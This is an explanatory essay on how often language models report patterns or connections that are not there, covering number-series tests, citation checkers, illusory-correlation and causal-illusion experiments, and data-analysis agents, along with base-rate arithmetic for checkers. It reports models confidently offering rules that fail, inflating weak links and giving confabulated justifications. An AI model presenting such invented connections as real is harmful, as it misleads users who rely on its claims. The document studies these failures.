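# Checking the connections that language models claim to find

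## What makes a claimed connection credible?

A language model asked to find a pattern usually reports one, whether or not one exists. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, gave several models the numbers 2, 33, 9, 25 and 51 and asked each to explain the regularity in one sentence. The numbers were random, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered that the series alternates between adding 31 and subtracting 24. This rule fits the first two steps but fails at the third, because 9 plus 31 is 40, not 25.

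Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the sense that its rule fits the whole list. The rule starts with 2 and 33, then squares 3, 5, 7 and so on, adding two at every odd position from the fifth onward, which gives 9, 25 and 51. But fitting five numbers is easy, because some polynomial of degree four or lower passes exactly through any five values. The one through these five gives −68 as the sixth number, where Gemini's rule gives 81. The random process picked whole numbers from 1 to 99 without using either rule. Ishikawa and colleagues graded Gemini's rule as a correct description that does not match how the series arose. That seems fair, but a user who took the rule for the reason behind the numbers would be wrong.

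A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions. Here, a claimed connection is a statement by such a model that some items share a pattern, cause, source or meaning.

### True items, false link

A claimed connection can be false even when every item in it is true. This differs from the better-known failure, the hallucinated fact, in which a model asserts something untrue about the world, such as the existence of a book that nobody wrote. Ishikawa and colleagues chose the number series partly because it leaves almost no room for hallucinated facts, which let them test pattern-finding separately from knowledge.

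Checking a claimed connection takes more than checking its parts, and citations are a practical example. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a collection of 2,526 bibliography entries, some sound and some faulty, for testing software that screens papers for invented references. In one of its 14 types of fault, the entry combines the title of a real paper with the author list of a different real paper. Separate searches for the title and the authors both succeed, so only looking them up together reveals the error. Kim and colleagues also call this a hallucination, so the terminology is not settled.

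A model's fluent justification for its claim doesn't help much either. It may be a confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation made up to fit the conclusion rather than to report what produced it. GPT-4.1's rule and Gemini's rule read equally well, so a reader has to do the arithmetic to discover that one fails by its own criteria.

People also see links that are not there. The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word apophenia for this in 1958, in a book on the beginnings of schizophrenia. *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* (Chun, Brugger and Kwapil, 2019) quotes his description in English as an "unmotivated seeing of connections" accompanied by a "specific experience of an abnormal meaningfulness". Conrad's patients read too much into things they really perceived, and he distinguished this from hallucination. *Do delusions have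 and give meaning?* recounts that in the stage he called apophany, the meaning comes to the patient as a revelation.

Psychologists have since extended the term "apophenia" to healthy people. Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017), in *Connecting the dots*, found that seeing patterns in random coin tosses is associated with belief in conspiracies and the supernatural. *Apophenia as the disposition to false positives* (2020) treats apophenia as a tendency toward false positives and measures it by error rates on computer tasks. This definition is the most useful here because it can be applied to a language model by counting its mistakes, without assuming anything about what the model experiences.

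### What a check lets through

Counting mistakes requires three terms. The proposer is the model or step that produces a guess. The checker, called a "verifier" in many papers, is the model, program or person that accepts or rejects the guess. A validation pass is a separate step after the guess whose only task is to accept or reject it.

A false positive is a connection that someone reports or accepts but that is not real. Precision is the share of accepted connections that are real, and recall is the share of real connections that the checker accepts. The base rate is the share of all proposed connections, before any checking, that are real. People tend to forget the base rate, but it often matters more than anything about the checker.

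Suppose a model proposes 1,000 connections, of which 20 are real, and a checker accepts 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. The checker accepts 18 real connections and 196 false ones, so its precision, the share of accepted connections that are real, is 8.4%. If 500 of the 1,000 proposals were real, the same checker would accept 450 real connections and 100 false ones, and its precision would be 81.8%.

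| | 20 real among 1,000 | 500 real among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real connections accepted | 18 | 450 |
| False connections accepted | 196 | 100 |
| Precision | 8.4% | 81.8% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |

The checker is the same in both columns, but a user who believes a connection it accepts will be wrong eleven times out of twelve in the first column and less than one time in five in the second.

The general formula takes one line. Write *b* for the base rate, *t* for the share of real connections accepted and *f* for the share of false ones accepted. Then:

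precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The effect of a check is easier to see in odds. Before the check, the odds that a proposal is real are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Acceptance multiplies those odds by *t*/*f*, here 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, giving 4.5 to 49. Starting from even odds, the same multiplication gives 4.5 to 1. An acceptance is equally strong evidence in both columns of the table, and the results differ only because the starting odds differ. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026), a mathematical note on chains of checks, calls *t* and *f* the true-accept and false-accept rates and uses their ratio to measure a check's value.

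For half of the accepted connections to be real at the 2% base rate, a checker that accepts 18 of the 20 real ones can accept at most 18 of the 980 false ones, a false-accept rate below 2%. For nine in ten to be real, it can accept at most two false ones. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't show how many of the accepted connections are false. A program that rejects everything would find no real connections but be right 98% of the time, while the checker in the example is right about 80% of the time.

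This argument comes from the interpretation of medical tests, where a positive result for a rare disease is often wrong even when the test is good. Ioannidis (2005) applied it to science in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, arguing that whether a research finding is likely to be true depends in part on the ratio of real to non-existent relationships among those a field investigates. According to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, critics answered that Ioannidis's assumptions were too pessimistic. The arithmetic is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, so reasonable disagreement is about the numbers that go into it.

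Some of those numbers have been measured for language models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) pools the verdicts of eight language models that judged answers to competition mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. At those rates, precision would be about 3.6% with a base rate of 2%, and about 65% with a base rate of 50%. The checker in the worked example is stricter than these judges. The answers came from Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, so the figures are a reference point rather than an estimate for the best current systems.

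The citation checkers in *HALLMARK* show how the base rate can even reverse a ranking. Their task is to flag faulty citations, so a false positive is a sound citation that the checker flags. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 48% of the faulty citations and 5% of the sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 92% and 16%. In a batch of 1,000 citations with 20 faulty ones, Sonnet would catch nearly twice as many of the faulty ones as Gemini, but a smaller share of its flags would be right. It would raise about 176 flags, of which 10% would be right, while Gemini would raise about 59, of which 16% would be right. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a missed fault would do and how much time people have to look through wrong flags. Kim and colleagues conclude that a person still has to review every flag, and that the false-positive rate is what limits the use of these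 tools.

Faulty entries make up more than half of *HALLMARK*'s main test sets. A benchmark needs enough valid and faulty entries to measure how often a checker accepts each kind. But precision on a balanced test is a poor guide to precision in use, where real connections (or faulty citations) may be one in fifty. The two acceptance rates carry over to use better than precision does.

A checker's false-accept rate can change with the proposer, because it depends on which false connections the checker sees. Han points out that a checker can be excellent on random errors and poor on the errors its own proposer tends to make, and so insists on measuring the rate on the proposer's own mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring the checker again whenever the proposer changes. The 20% in the worked example should therefore not be read as a fixed property of the checker.

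Whether something counts as false can also depend on the definition used. A citation that names a real paper but the wrong conference may or may not count as hallucinated, and Kim and colleagues found that this choice changes which checker performs best. Claimed connections raise this problem constantly, because two things nearly always have something in common. The claim that two reports reflect the same anxiety is much harder to score than the claim that they have the same author. Until someone defines what would make such a vague connection false, the precision of claims about it can't be measured.

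### Guess freely, then filter

The usual way to use a model that guesses too readily is to let it guess and then filter the results. In this propose-then-check design, one step produces candidates with little restraint and another rejects most of them. The essayist Gwern describes the design clearly in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), which set out to explain why language models had not yet produced a genuine breakthrough. That premise is now out of date, but the design does not depend on it.

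Gwern proposes a search for connections modeled on the wandering human mind. A program draws two pieces of text at random from a store and prompts a language model to find deep, non-obvious connections between them, speculating if necessary. A second prompt has a model critique the result and score it from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. High-scoring results go back into the store, where they can form new pairs. Gwern expects almost all combinations to be useless and the search to cost perhaps up to twenty times as much as ordinary use. The scheme is supposed to work anyway because judging an idea is easier than producing one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than thinking of one. Gwern calls this difference the generator-verifier gap.

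A pun is good if it strikes the listener as good, but a claimed cause or common source can strike everyone as a good explanation and still be wrong. None of the three scores from Gwern's critic measures whether a connection is true. Gemini's rule for the random numbers would score quite well because it is surprising, well formed, and leads to a testable prediction, that the next number is 81. The critic selects for interest, which is sensible for a daydream, but a high score is weak evidence that the connection exists.

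The first step also makes false findings more likely because it pairs concepts at random. Ioannidis lists a large number of tested relationships, with little preselection, among the conditions that make a finding less likely to be true. A store of 1,000 concepts contains 499,500 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 has a real connection, the checker from the worked example would accept about 45 real connections and nearly 100,000 false ones. Restricting the search to likelier pairs would raise the base rate. But Gwern suspects that the most far-flung pairs may be the important ones, and if so, the restriction would exclude the connections most worth finding.

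A false connection saved to the store can then lead to more false connections, because the program uses it to make further guesses. Gwern asks whether results need outside review before the program saves them, since the search is "dangerously self-adversarial". A process that tries many candidates and keeps whatever passes will tend to accumulate the errors that the checker misses.

Rejecting a real connection does a different kind of harm. Han notes that when a system keeps retrying until an answer passes, wrongly rejecting a correct answer takes extra time but doesn't reduce precision. That is true of a mathematics problem, where the correct answer will probably come up again. But a rare connection may come up only once, so a checker with low recall is likely to lose it.

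To judge a single impressive result, readers also need to know how many guesses were made to get it. In a forum discussion of *LLM Daydreaming*, one commenter doubted a story about a model that had solved a step in a chemical synthesis, because perhaps models suggest many ideas and people hear only about the ones that worked. Without the number of failures, readers have no base rate and can't tell a lucky guess from a reliable method.

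The credibility of a claimed connection depends on how it was filtered, and there are four broad kinds of filter. In a self-check, the model that made the guess examines it again with no new evidence. A separate checker is a different model, or a fresh session of the same one, that judges the guess, though two checkers with the same blind spots add little to each other. An external check uses evidence from outside any model, such as a database, an experiment or a program that verifies proofs. A test against chance runs the same procedure on null data, meaning random or shuffled input in which any connection is false by construction, and counts how many connections it reports.

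Any checker that does the addition, including GPT-4.1 itself, should reject GPT-4.1's rule for 2, 33, 9, 25 and 51. Gemini's rule for the same numbers passes that check, so exposing it requires finding out where the numbers came from, or giving Gemini a few hundred more random series and seeing how often it returns a rule that fits.

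## How often do language models report patterns that are not there?

When data contain no pattern, language models report one at rates ranging from almost never to nearly nine times in ten. Much of this variation comes from how the request is worded. The rules for the series 2, 33, 9, 25 and 51 came from a small trial run. In their main experiment, Ishikawa and colleagues gave five models 724 other series and asked for the rule behind each one.

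### Rules for random numbers

The request began "Please explain the regularity in the following number series in one sentence", followed by an instruction not to list all the numbers together in the answer, and then five numbers. This wording implies that a regularity exists, but only some of the series had one.

The simplest series were arithmetic, such as 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, and geometric, where each number is the previous one multiplied by a fixed amount. In a difference series, such as 4, 7, 11, 16, 22, the gaps grow by a constant amount. Ishikawa and colleagues also made spoiled versions of all three kinds, with one number off by 1. They made two kinds of random series, one with numbers picked at random from 1 to 99 and the other rising by a random amount from 1 to 10 at each step.

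The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Together they produced 3,620 answers, which o3 graded. An answer counted as a success if its rule fitted the five numbers, even if the rule had nothing to do with how the series was made. For the spoiled and random series, o3 also accepted the answer that the series was random.

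Ishikawa and colleagues then repeated the experiment, adding a sentence to the request that told the model it "may respond that it is a random series" if it found no significant regularity. The table gives the average success rate of the five models under each wording.

| Kind of series | Number of series | Original request | "Random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81 | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric | 81 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
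| Difference | 100 | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Arithmetic, one number off | 81 | 41.7% | 53.8% |
| Geometric, one number off | 81 | 34.1% | 44.7% |
| Difference, one number off | 100 | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Random, increasing | 100 | 35.4% | 56.4% |
| Random | 100 | 26.8% | 78.0% |

The 26.8% in the bottom row overstates how well the models did, because it includes false positives in which a rule happened to fit random numbers. o3 graded only 12.8% of the answers as "random", although it may have put a few more that belonged there under "matches how the series was made". Under the original request, the models therefore offered a rule for between 73% and 87% of the random series. With the extra sentence, that fell to between 22% and 24%.

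Some accidental fits are impressive. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 accurately described two interwoven series, one falling by 27 each time and the other rising by 24. The rising series has only two members, so any two increasing numbers would fit that kind of pattern. The falling series fits because the first, third and fifth numbers are evenly spaced, which happens by chance in about one random series in 200.

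For four of the five models, most of the false rules disappeared when the extra sentence allowed for there being none. Success on the random series rose from 8% to 83% for GPT-4.1, from 52% to 94% for o3, from 43% to 97% for o4-mini and from zero to 86% for Llama 3.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 31% to 30%, so this remedy doesn't work for every model.

Inviting the models to say "random" also worked less well on random series that increase. Even with the invitation, they called only about 36% of these series random. The invitation seems to help less the more orderly the noise looks. Real data more often look like these series than like independently drawn random numbers, since sales, temperatures and populations tend to drift in one direction for a while.

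Permission to answer "random" did no harm on intact series, but it reduced correct descriptions of difference series with one number off by 1. This drop doesn't appear in the success rates because the scoring counts "random" as a success, even though an obvious rule explains nearly all of such a series. Under the original request, o4-mini correctly described 64% of these series. With permission to say "random", its success rate rose to 86%, but 59 of those 86 percentage points were answers of "random", so correct descriptions fell to 27%.

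Some of the rules were strange. Ishikawa and colleagues report that o3 and o4-mini explained series by atomic numbers, football players, the piano, tarot, the Bible and telephone country codes, and that these explanations did not match the numbers. More ordinary rules also failed. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed reversing the digits of each number and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. The first step works, because reversing 54 gives 45 and adding 29 gives 74. But reversing 74 gives 47, and the next number is 24, while subtracting 29 from 47 gives 18 and adding 29 gives 76.

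o3 was both one of the models tested and the grader, and it accepted only 52 of its own 100 answers on the random series. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 offers patterns that it can itself recognize as wrong. At least 28 of the 52 accepted answers were "random", so o3 proposed at most 72 rules and rejected 48 of them, or at least two thirds.

But the grading prompt included how each series had been made, and being told that numbers are random gives a grader a reason to distrust any rule for them. Arithmetic alone could have exposed many of the rejected rules, as with the reversed digits, so the inference may well be right. However, the experiment doesn't show how many o3 would have caught without that information. o3 also mislabeled some answers in a trial on 21 that Ishikawa and colleagues had labeled themselves. It gave the same label 17 times, though only one of its four errors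 confused an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one.

### Choosing the group with more good reports

Most claimed connections concern people, companies and events, not numbers. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested such claims with three tasks adapted from psychology experiments on people.

In the community task, the subject reads 39 statements about two groups of animals and picks a teammate from one of them. The larger group has 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 good and 4 bad, so the proportions are identical. In the investment task, the subject reads 36 statements about two companies and buys stock in one of them. The larger company has 16 positive and 8 negative statements, and the smaller has 8 positive and 4 negative, so the proportions again match.

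The third task uses two stories with no numerical data. In one, your boss and a coworker exchange far more emails than usual the day before your meeting about a promotion, and you don't get the promotion. In the other, the families of the owners of three construction companies stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices sharply. The subject rates how connected the events are from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), with 4 labeled "uncertain".

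Mai and colleagues recruited 100 people for each task and asked each of nine models 100 times. They measured the illusion as the strength of the link a subject perceived minus the strength the evidence supported. They treated picking the smaller option half the time as unbiased in the two choice tasks, and a rating of 4 as unbiased for the stories.

| | Chose smaller animal group | Chose smaller company | Rating of connection (1–7) |
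|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

All nine models are now out of date, and several are small. The newest is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The averages suggest that models see more illusory patterns than people do, as Mai and colleagues conclude. But in the investment task, GPT-5.2, Llama 8B and Gemma were no further from an even split than people were, or leaned the other way.

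A bigger problem is the assumption that an unbiased chooser would split evenly. Suppose someone knows nothing about the two animal groups and treats every possible rate of good behavior as equally likely beforehand. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After *s* good reports out of *n*, the best estimate of a group's rate is then

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This gives 19/28, or 0.679, for the larger group and 10/15, or 0.667, for the smaller one. The formula moves every estimate toward one half, and moves it further when there is less evidence. Because most reports in both groups are good, the larger group gets the higher estimate.

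Even this tiny difference is enough to settle a forced choice. A perfectly rational chooser with this prior would pick the larger group every time and score 0% in the first column of the table, below all nine models. It would therefore have the strongest illusion on the measure that Mai and colleagues use.

Other starting beliefs favor the smaller group. For example, if experience suggests that nine out of ten animals behave well, and that experience counts for as much as ten reports, the estimates become 0.750 for the larger group and 0.783 for the smaller. If the two estimates are equal, always picking the same group isn't a mistake, because either choice is equally good. The instructions also called for a "general impression" and stated that there was no right or wrong answer. So a preference for the larger group is not by itself evidence of an illusion.

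The comparison with people has a related weakness. A hundred people have different starting beliefs and tastes, so their choices can cancel out, but asking one model a hundred times is more like asking one person a hundred times. A slight preference could make the model's choices nearly unanimous while being almost invisible in the choices of a hundred people.

Mai and colleagues ran a control that partly answers the objection about the prior. They kept one group larger but gave it a lower share of good reports. The table compares the raw shares with the estimates from a uniform prior.

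| Comparison (larger v smaller) | Raw share of good reports | Estimate from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, original: 18 of 26 v 9 of 13 | 69.2% v 69.2% | 67.9% v 66.7% |
| Animals, control: 16 of 24 v 9 of 13 | 66.7% v 69.2% | 65.4% v 66.7% |
| Companies, original: 16 of 24 v 8 of 12 | 66.7% v 66.7% | 65.4% v 64.3% |
| Companies, control: 14 of 22 v 8 of 12 | 63.6% v 66.7% | 62.5% v 64.3% |

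In the control, a chooser with a uniform prior should pick the smaller group, but the four models that Mai and colleagues tested mostly didn't. GPT-4o picked the smaller animal group 22% of the time, Llama 8B 28%, GPT-5.2 31% and Qwen2.5 35%. With companies, three of the four again favored the larger group, while Llama 8B picked the smaller one 57% of the time.

So a uniform prior can't explain the models' choices, but a slightly more skeptical one can. A uniform prior is equivalent to two imaginary reports, one good and one bad. If the prior is instead equivalent to more than about five reports, still evenly split, the larger animal group again has the higher estimate. With six, for instance, the estimates are 63.3% for the larger group and 63.2% for the smaller. For the companies, the same change takes more than eight. Neither prior seems unreasonable for someone judging strangers from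 a few anecdotes.

The control therefore only partly answers the objection. A stronger version would give the larger group 14 good reports out of 26 and the smaller one 11 out of 13. With those numbers, no evenly split prior, however strong, would put the larger group ahead, so a model that still preferred the larger group would clearly be wrong.

Other controls show that the models' choices depended partly on proportions. When both animal groups had 13 reports but one had 9 good ones and the other 7, the four models picked the worse group between 20% and 39% of the time. When the groups were equal in both size and quality, most choices were split about evenly. But GPT-4o picked the animal group that had been smaller only 37% of the time, which suggests that the particular statements or labels also affected its choices.

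### Two events close together

The stories about the promotion and the price rises are better evidence of overreading. The baseline is debatable here too. Three competitors who meet shortly before they all raise prices are behaving much as a price-fixing ring would, so a rating somewhat above 4 seems sensible. People averaged 4.34, but GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24, which is above "very likely". Mai and colleagues found similar results with eight more stories, on subjects such as scholarships, leases and restaurant inspections.

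The controls make the high ratings harder to defend. In one version, the promotion decision came before the emails, which makes a link less likely. In another, records show that the coworker influenced the committee and that the owners agreed on the price increases.

| Model | Evidence against | Original story | Direct evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
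| Llama 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

The ratings move in the right direction, so the models respond to evidence. But GPT-5.2 rates the ambiguous story 83% of the way from the lowest rating to the highest, and a written record of the conspiracy raises the rating by less than one point. A suspicious coincidence should be rated further below proof than that. Qwen2.5's ratings look much more sensible, with the ambiguous story about halfway between the two extremes.

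Asking the models to think step by step lowered the ratings somewhat, but on average they stayed 11% above those of the human participants.

Mai and colleagues also studied three of the smaller open models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which become active on a recognizable kind of text. They compared how active the features were under the original prompt and under a prompt that included a reminder to avoid unsupported conclusions. In the community task, the reminder raised the activity of features for bad behavior by 9% to 17%. In the stories, it raised the activity of features for weighing evidence and considering alternatives.

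The wording of the reminders could explain these shifts, which makes them less informative. The reminder for the animals told the model to label each statement as positive or negative and listed words such as "harmful" and "careless". The one for the stories asked for alternative explanations and for evidence on both sides. Features for those subjects would become more active simply because the prompt mentioned them. A neutral reminder of similar length produced smaller or inconsistent changes, which rules out length as the cause but not wording.

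Mai and colleagues also tested more directly whether the model's internal activity affected its answers. They took the ten features that the reminder had shifted most and pushed the activity in the same direction, without giving the model the reminder. In Llama 8B, the share of choices for the smaller animal group rose from 17% to 35%, and the average story rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48. The other two models' answers shifted in the same way.

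These features do affect the answers, but how specific they are is open to doubt. When Mai and colleagues repeated the push in Llama 8B with ten randomly chosen features, moving each as the reminder had moved it, the share rose to 29%, two thirds of the full effect. For the stories, the random features produced a little over two fifths of the full effect. Pushing in an arbitrary direction did almost nothing. The experiment suggests that pushing a model toward the state the reminder puts it in has some of the reminder's effect, but it doesn't show that a handful of features are responsible for an illusion.

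### Medicines that make no difference

Causal claims allow a cleaner test because the right answer can be determined from the data. If 40 of 100 patients recover with a pill, and 40 of 100 recover without it, the records are no evidence that the pill helped. Psychologists have long used such cases to study the illusion of causality in people, who tend to notice the patients who took the pill and recovered.

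Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 cases of this kind for *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* Each case lists between 20 and 100 patients and states whether each one took the treatment and whether they recovered. The recovery rate is the same with and without treatment. The model plays a doctor or medical researcher and rates the treatment from 0 ("non-effective") to 100 ("totally effective"), answering only with a number.

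The right answer was 0, but the average rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o Mini, 40.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o Mini never answered 0, while Claude answered 0 in 4.6% of cases and Gemini in 20.5%.

Prior knowledge doesn't explain the high ratings. Some cases used real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, where a model might reasonably rely on medical knowledge over a short list of patients. Others used invented names, such as a medicine called Glimber for a disorder called Drizzlemorn. The ratings for invented and unnamed treatments were no lower than those for real drugs, and if anything slightly higher.

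The format probably explains some of the excess. A scale that stops at 0 can't record a treatment as harmful, so any uncertainty pushes the sensible answer up a little. The scale's midpoint, 50, is also oddly labelled "quite effective", and models may avoid extreme numbers in general. The order of the patients could matter too. One printed example opens with 13 patients in a row who all took the medicine and recovered.

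None of this comes close to justifying 75.7. But the ban on explanations also stopped the models from writing out the two recovery rates, which is the obvious way to solve the problem. Carro and colleagues included no treatments that worked, so their results don't measure how well the models distinguish useful medicines from useless ones. They also didn't test people on the same cases. All three models are long out of date, and the numbers are best read as a record of what models did in 2024 when they had to answer immediately.

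Results on causal reasoning are mixed. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares people and language models on problems that state which things cause which. People tend to treat two independent causes of the same effect as if one made the other more likely, but most of the models did not. The problems supply the causal structure, so solving them is a different skill from finding a link in raw data. Still, the result counts against the idea that models exaggerate connections in every setting.

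### Agents that analyze data

Newer models can write and run programs, so they no longer need to judge a table of numbers by eye, which helps in part. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had an agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 real datasets with a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They also gave it null data, which were copies of the datasets with every column shuffled separately. The agent analyzed each version 100 times, with small changes such as renamed columns or a hint about the expected answer.

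On five of the datasets, the agent leaned clearly toward yes on the real data, and its scores overlapped little with those on the shuffled copies. On five others, its average score on the real data was below 50, so it mostly reported no effect. The most worrying result came from the last dataset, caschools. The agent leaned toward yes with an average of 55.8, but its scores varied widely and overlapped with those on the shuffled copies by more than Rewolinski and colleagues allowed. Someone who ran the analysis once could easily have gotten a confident yes.

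The closest thing to a replication on recent models is a study of financial forecasting. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, generated 700 months of artificial stock returns and eight series that might help predict them. Four agents could analyze the data with their own programs. Each then had to report whether it had a model that would forecast better than the historical average. They were explicitly allowed to say that no such model existed.

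In 110 of the samples, none of the eight series had any connection with the returns. In another 80, one series had a weak but real connection, explaining 1% of the variation in monthly returns. Liu ran a conventional statistical test on the same data for comparison.

| | Reported a pattern where none existed | Reported a pattern where a weak one existed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
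| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% |

Recent models still report patterns in noise, even when they have programming tools and are explicitly allowed to answer that there is no pattern. Qwen3-32B, an older open model, reported a pattern almost as often when there was none as when there was one, so its answer gives the user almost no information. A positive report from Terra nearly doubles the odds that a pattern exists, while one from the conventional test multiplies them by about seven.

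The three commercial agents seem to tell real patterns from noise about as well as the conventional test does, but they report patterns on weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test until it raised false alarms as often as each agent did, there was no clear difference in how many real patterns the test and the agent found.

Part of the reason may be that, among eight irrelevant series, one will often look useful by luck. We can compare the models with an analyst who tests all eight and reports the best one without accounting for the other seven. In 80 of the samples without a pattern, this analyst would have made a false claim 51% of the time, which by chance is higher than the usual 39%. On the same 80 samples, Opus made a false claim 36% of the time and Terra 42%, so both did somewhat better than the analyst.

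Liu then added one sentence telling the agents to report a pattern only if it passed "at the 5% significance level", taking into account everything they had tried. False reports fell to 3% for Opus, 1% for Terra and zero for Sol. This resembles the result when Ishikawa and colleagues allowed the answer "random", but here the loss of real patterns is easy to measure. With the new instruction, Opus caught 45% of the real patterns, down from 74%. Terra's rate fell to 15%, from 71% in a fresh run without the instruction, and Sol's fell from 59% to 6%.

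For Opus, that looks like a reasonable trade-off, since a conventional test with a similar false-alarm rate would catch about 39% of the real patterns. Sol and Terra went too far in avoiding false alarms, since a test strict enough to raise one only 1% of the time would still find about a quarter of the real patterns.

A single sentence can also have the opposite effect. Using a separate set of samples, some with a pattern and some without, Liu told the agents either that earlier research pointed to a genuine signal or that finding one was very unlikely. The data were the same in both cases. Sol reported a pattern 59% of the time after the encouraging sentence and 19% after the discouraging one. The figures were 87% and 34% for Terra, and 61% and 32% for Opus. The encouraging sentence also increased the number of patterns reported in samples that had none.

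## Why does a model offer a connection instead of saying there is none?

A model offers a connection partly because of how the request is worded. Adding one sentence to the request can remove most of the false patterns or produce more of them. Training also contributes, because it has mostly rewarded models for giving an answer. Experiments support both causes. There is less direct evidence for two others, a habit of pleasing users and the many coincidences that can be found among the facts a model has learned.

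### Questions that assume an answer

A request to explain a connection presupposes that there is one. It is usually sensible to accept this assumption, because people who ask for a connection tend to have some reason to expect one. But a model that accepts it will report the best connection it can find, however poor.

Researchers have studied a similar weakness using false-premise questions, such as "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" (he won only one). *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models abstain (decline to give a definite answer) when they should. Saying "I don't know" counts as abstaining, and so does pointing out what is wrong with the question. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Besides false-premise questions, these include questions that nobody can answer yet and questions that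 leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about the right dose for it.

The models were good at abstaining on questions whose answers nobody knows, with nearly perfect results on one dataset. They did much worse on questions with false premises or missing information. Even Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the two best models on average, often gave a definite answer when it should have challenged the question. Size made almost no difference, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about equally well.

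A request for a pattern in five numbers is harder for a model to reject than a question about Einstein's second Nobel Prize. Historical records show that Einstein won only one, but no such record can show that five numbers have no rule, and some rule will always fit them. To answer that there is no pattern, the model has to dismiss every rule it can find as not worth reporting, and nothing in the request prompts it to.

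Models gave fewer false rules when Ishikawa and colleagues added a sentence allowing the answer "random", which is the best evidence that wording matters. They suggest that models have an "implicit compulsion" to answer any instruction they receive. But the added sentence both withdrew the assumption that a pattern exists and supplied an acceptable alternative answer, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

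Nor is the assumption the whole explanation. Liu's agents still reported patterns in noise, although their instructions allowed them to report none.

### What grading rewards

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess in an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right earns more points on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for an answer containing factual errors.

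Their remedy is to take points off for errors and to state the penalty in the question. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*). The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the average score is 4*p* − 3. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip.)

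| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores zero whether or not wrong answers are penalized. To maximize its expected score, a model should offer a rule that has a 10% chance of being right when there is no penalty, but should answer "I don't know" even when it has a 60% guess if the penalty is 3.

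Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model will make some errors after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, even if that text contains none. This is because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact that it has rarely or never seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, for example, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This argument explains invented facts better than false links between items that are all in front of the model, so the argument about grading matters more here.

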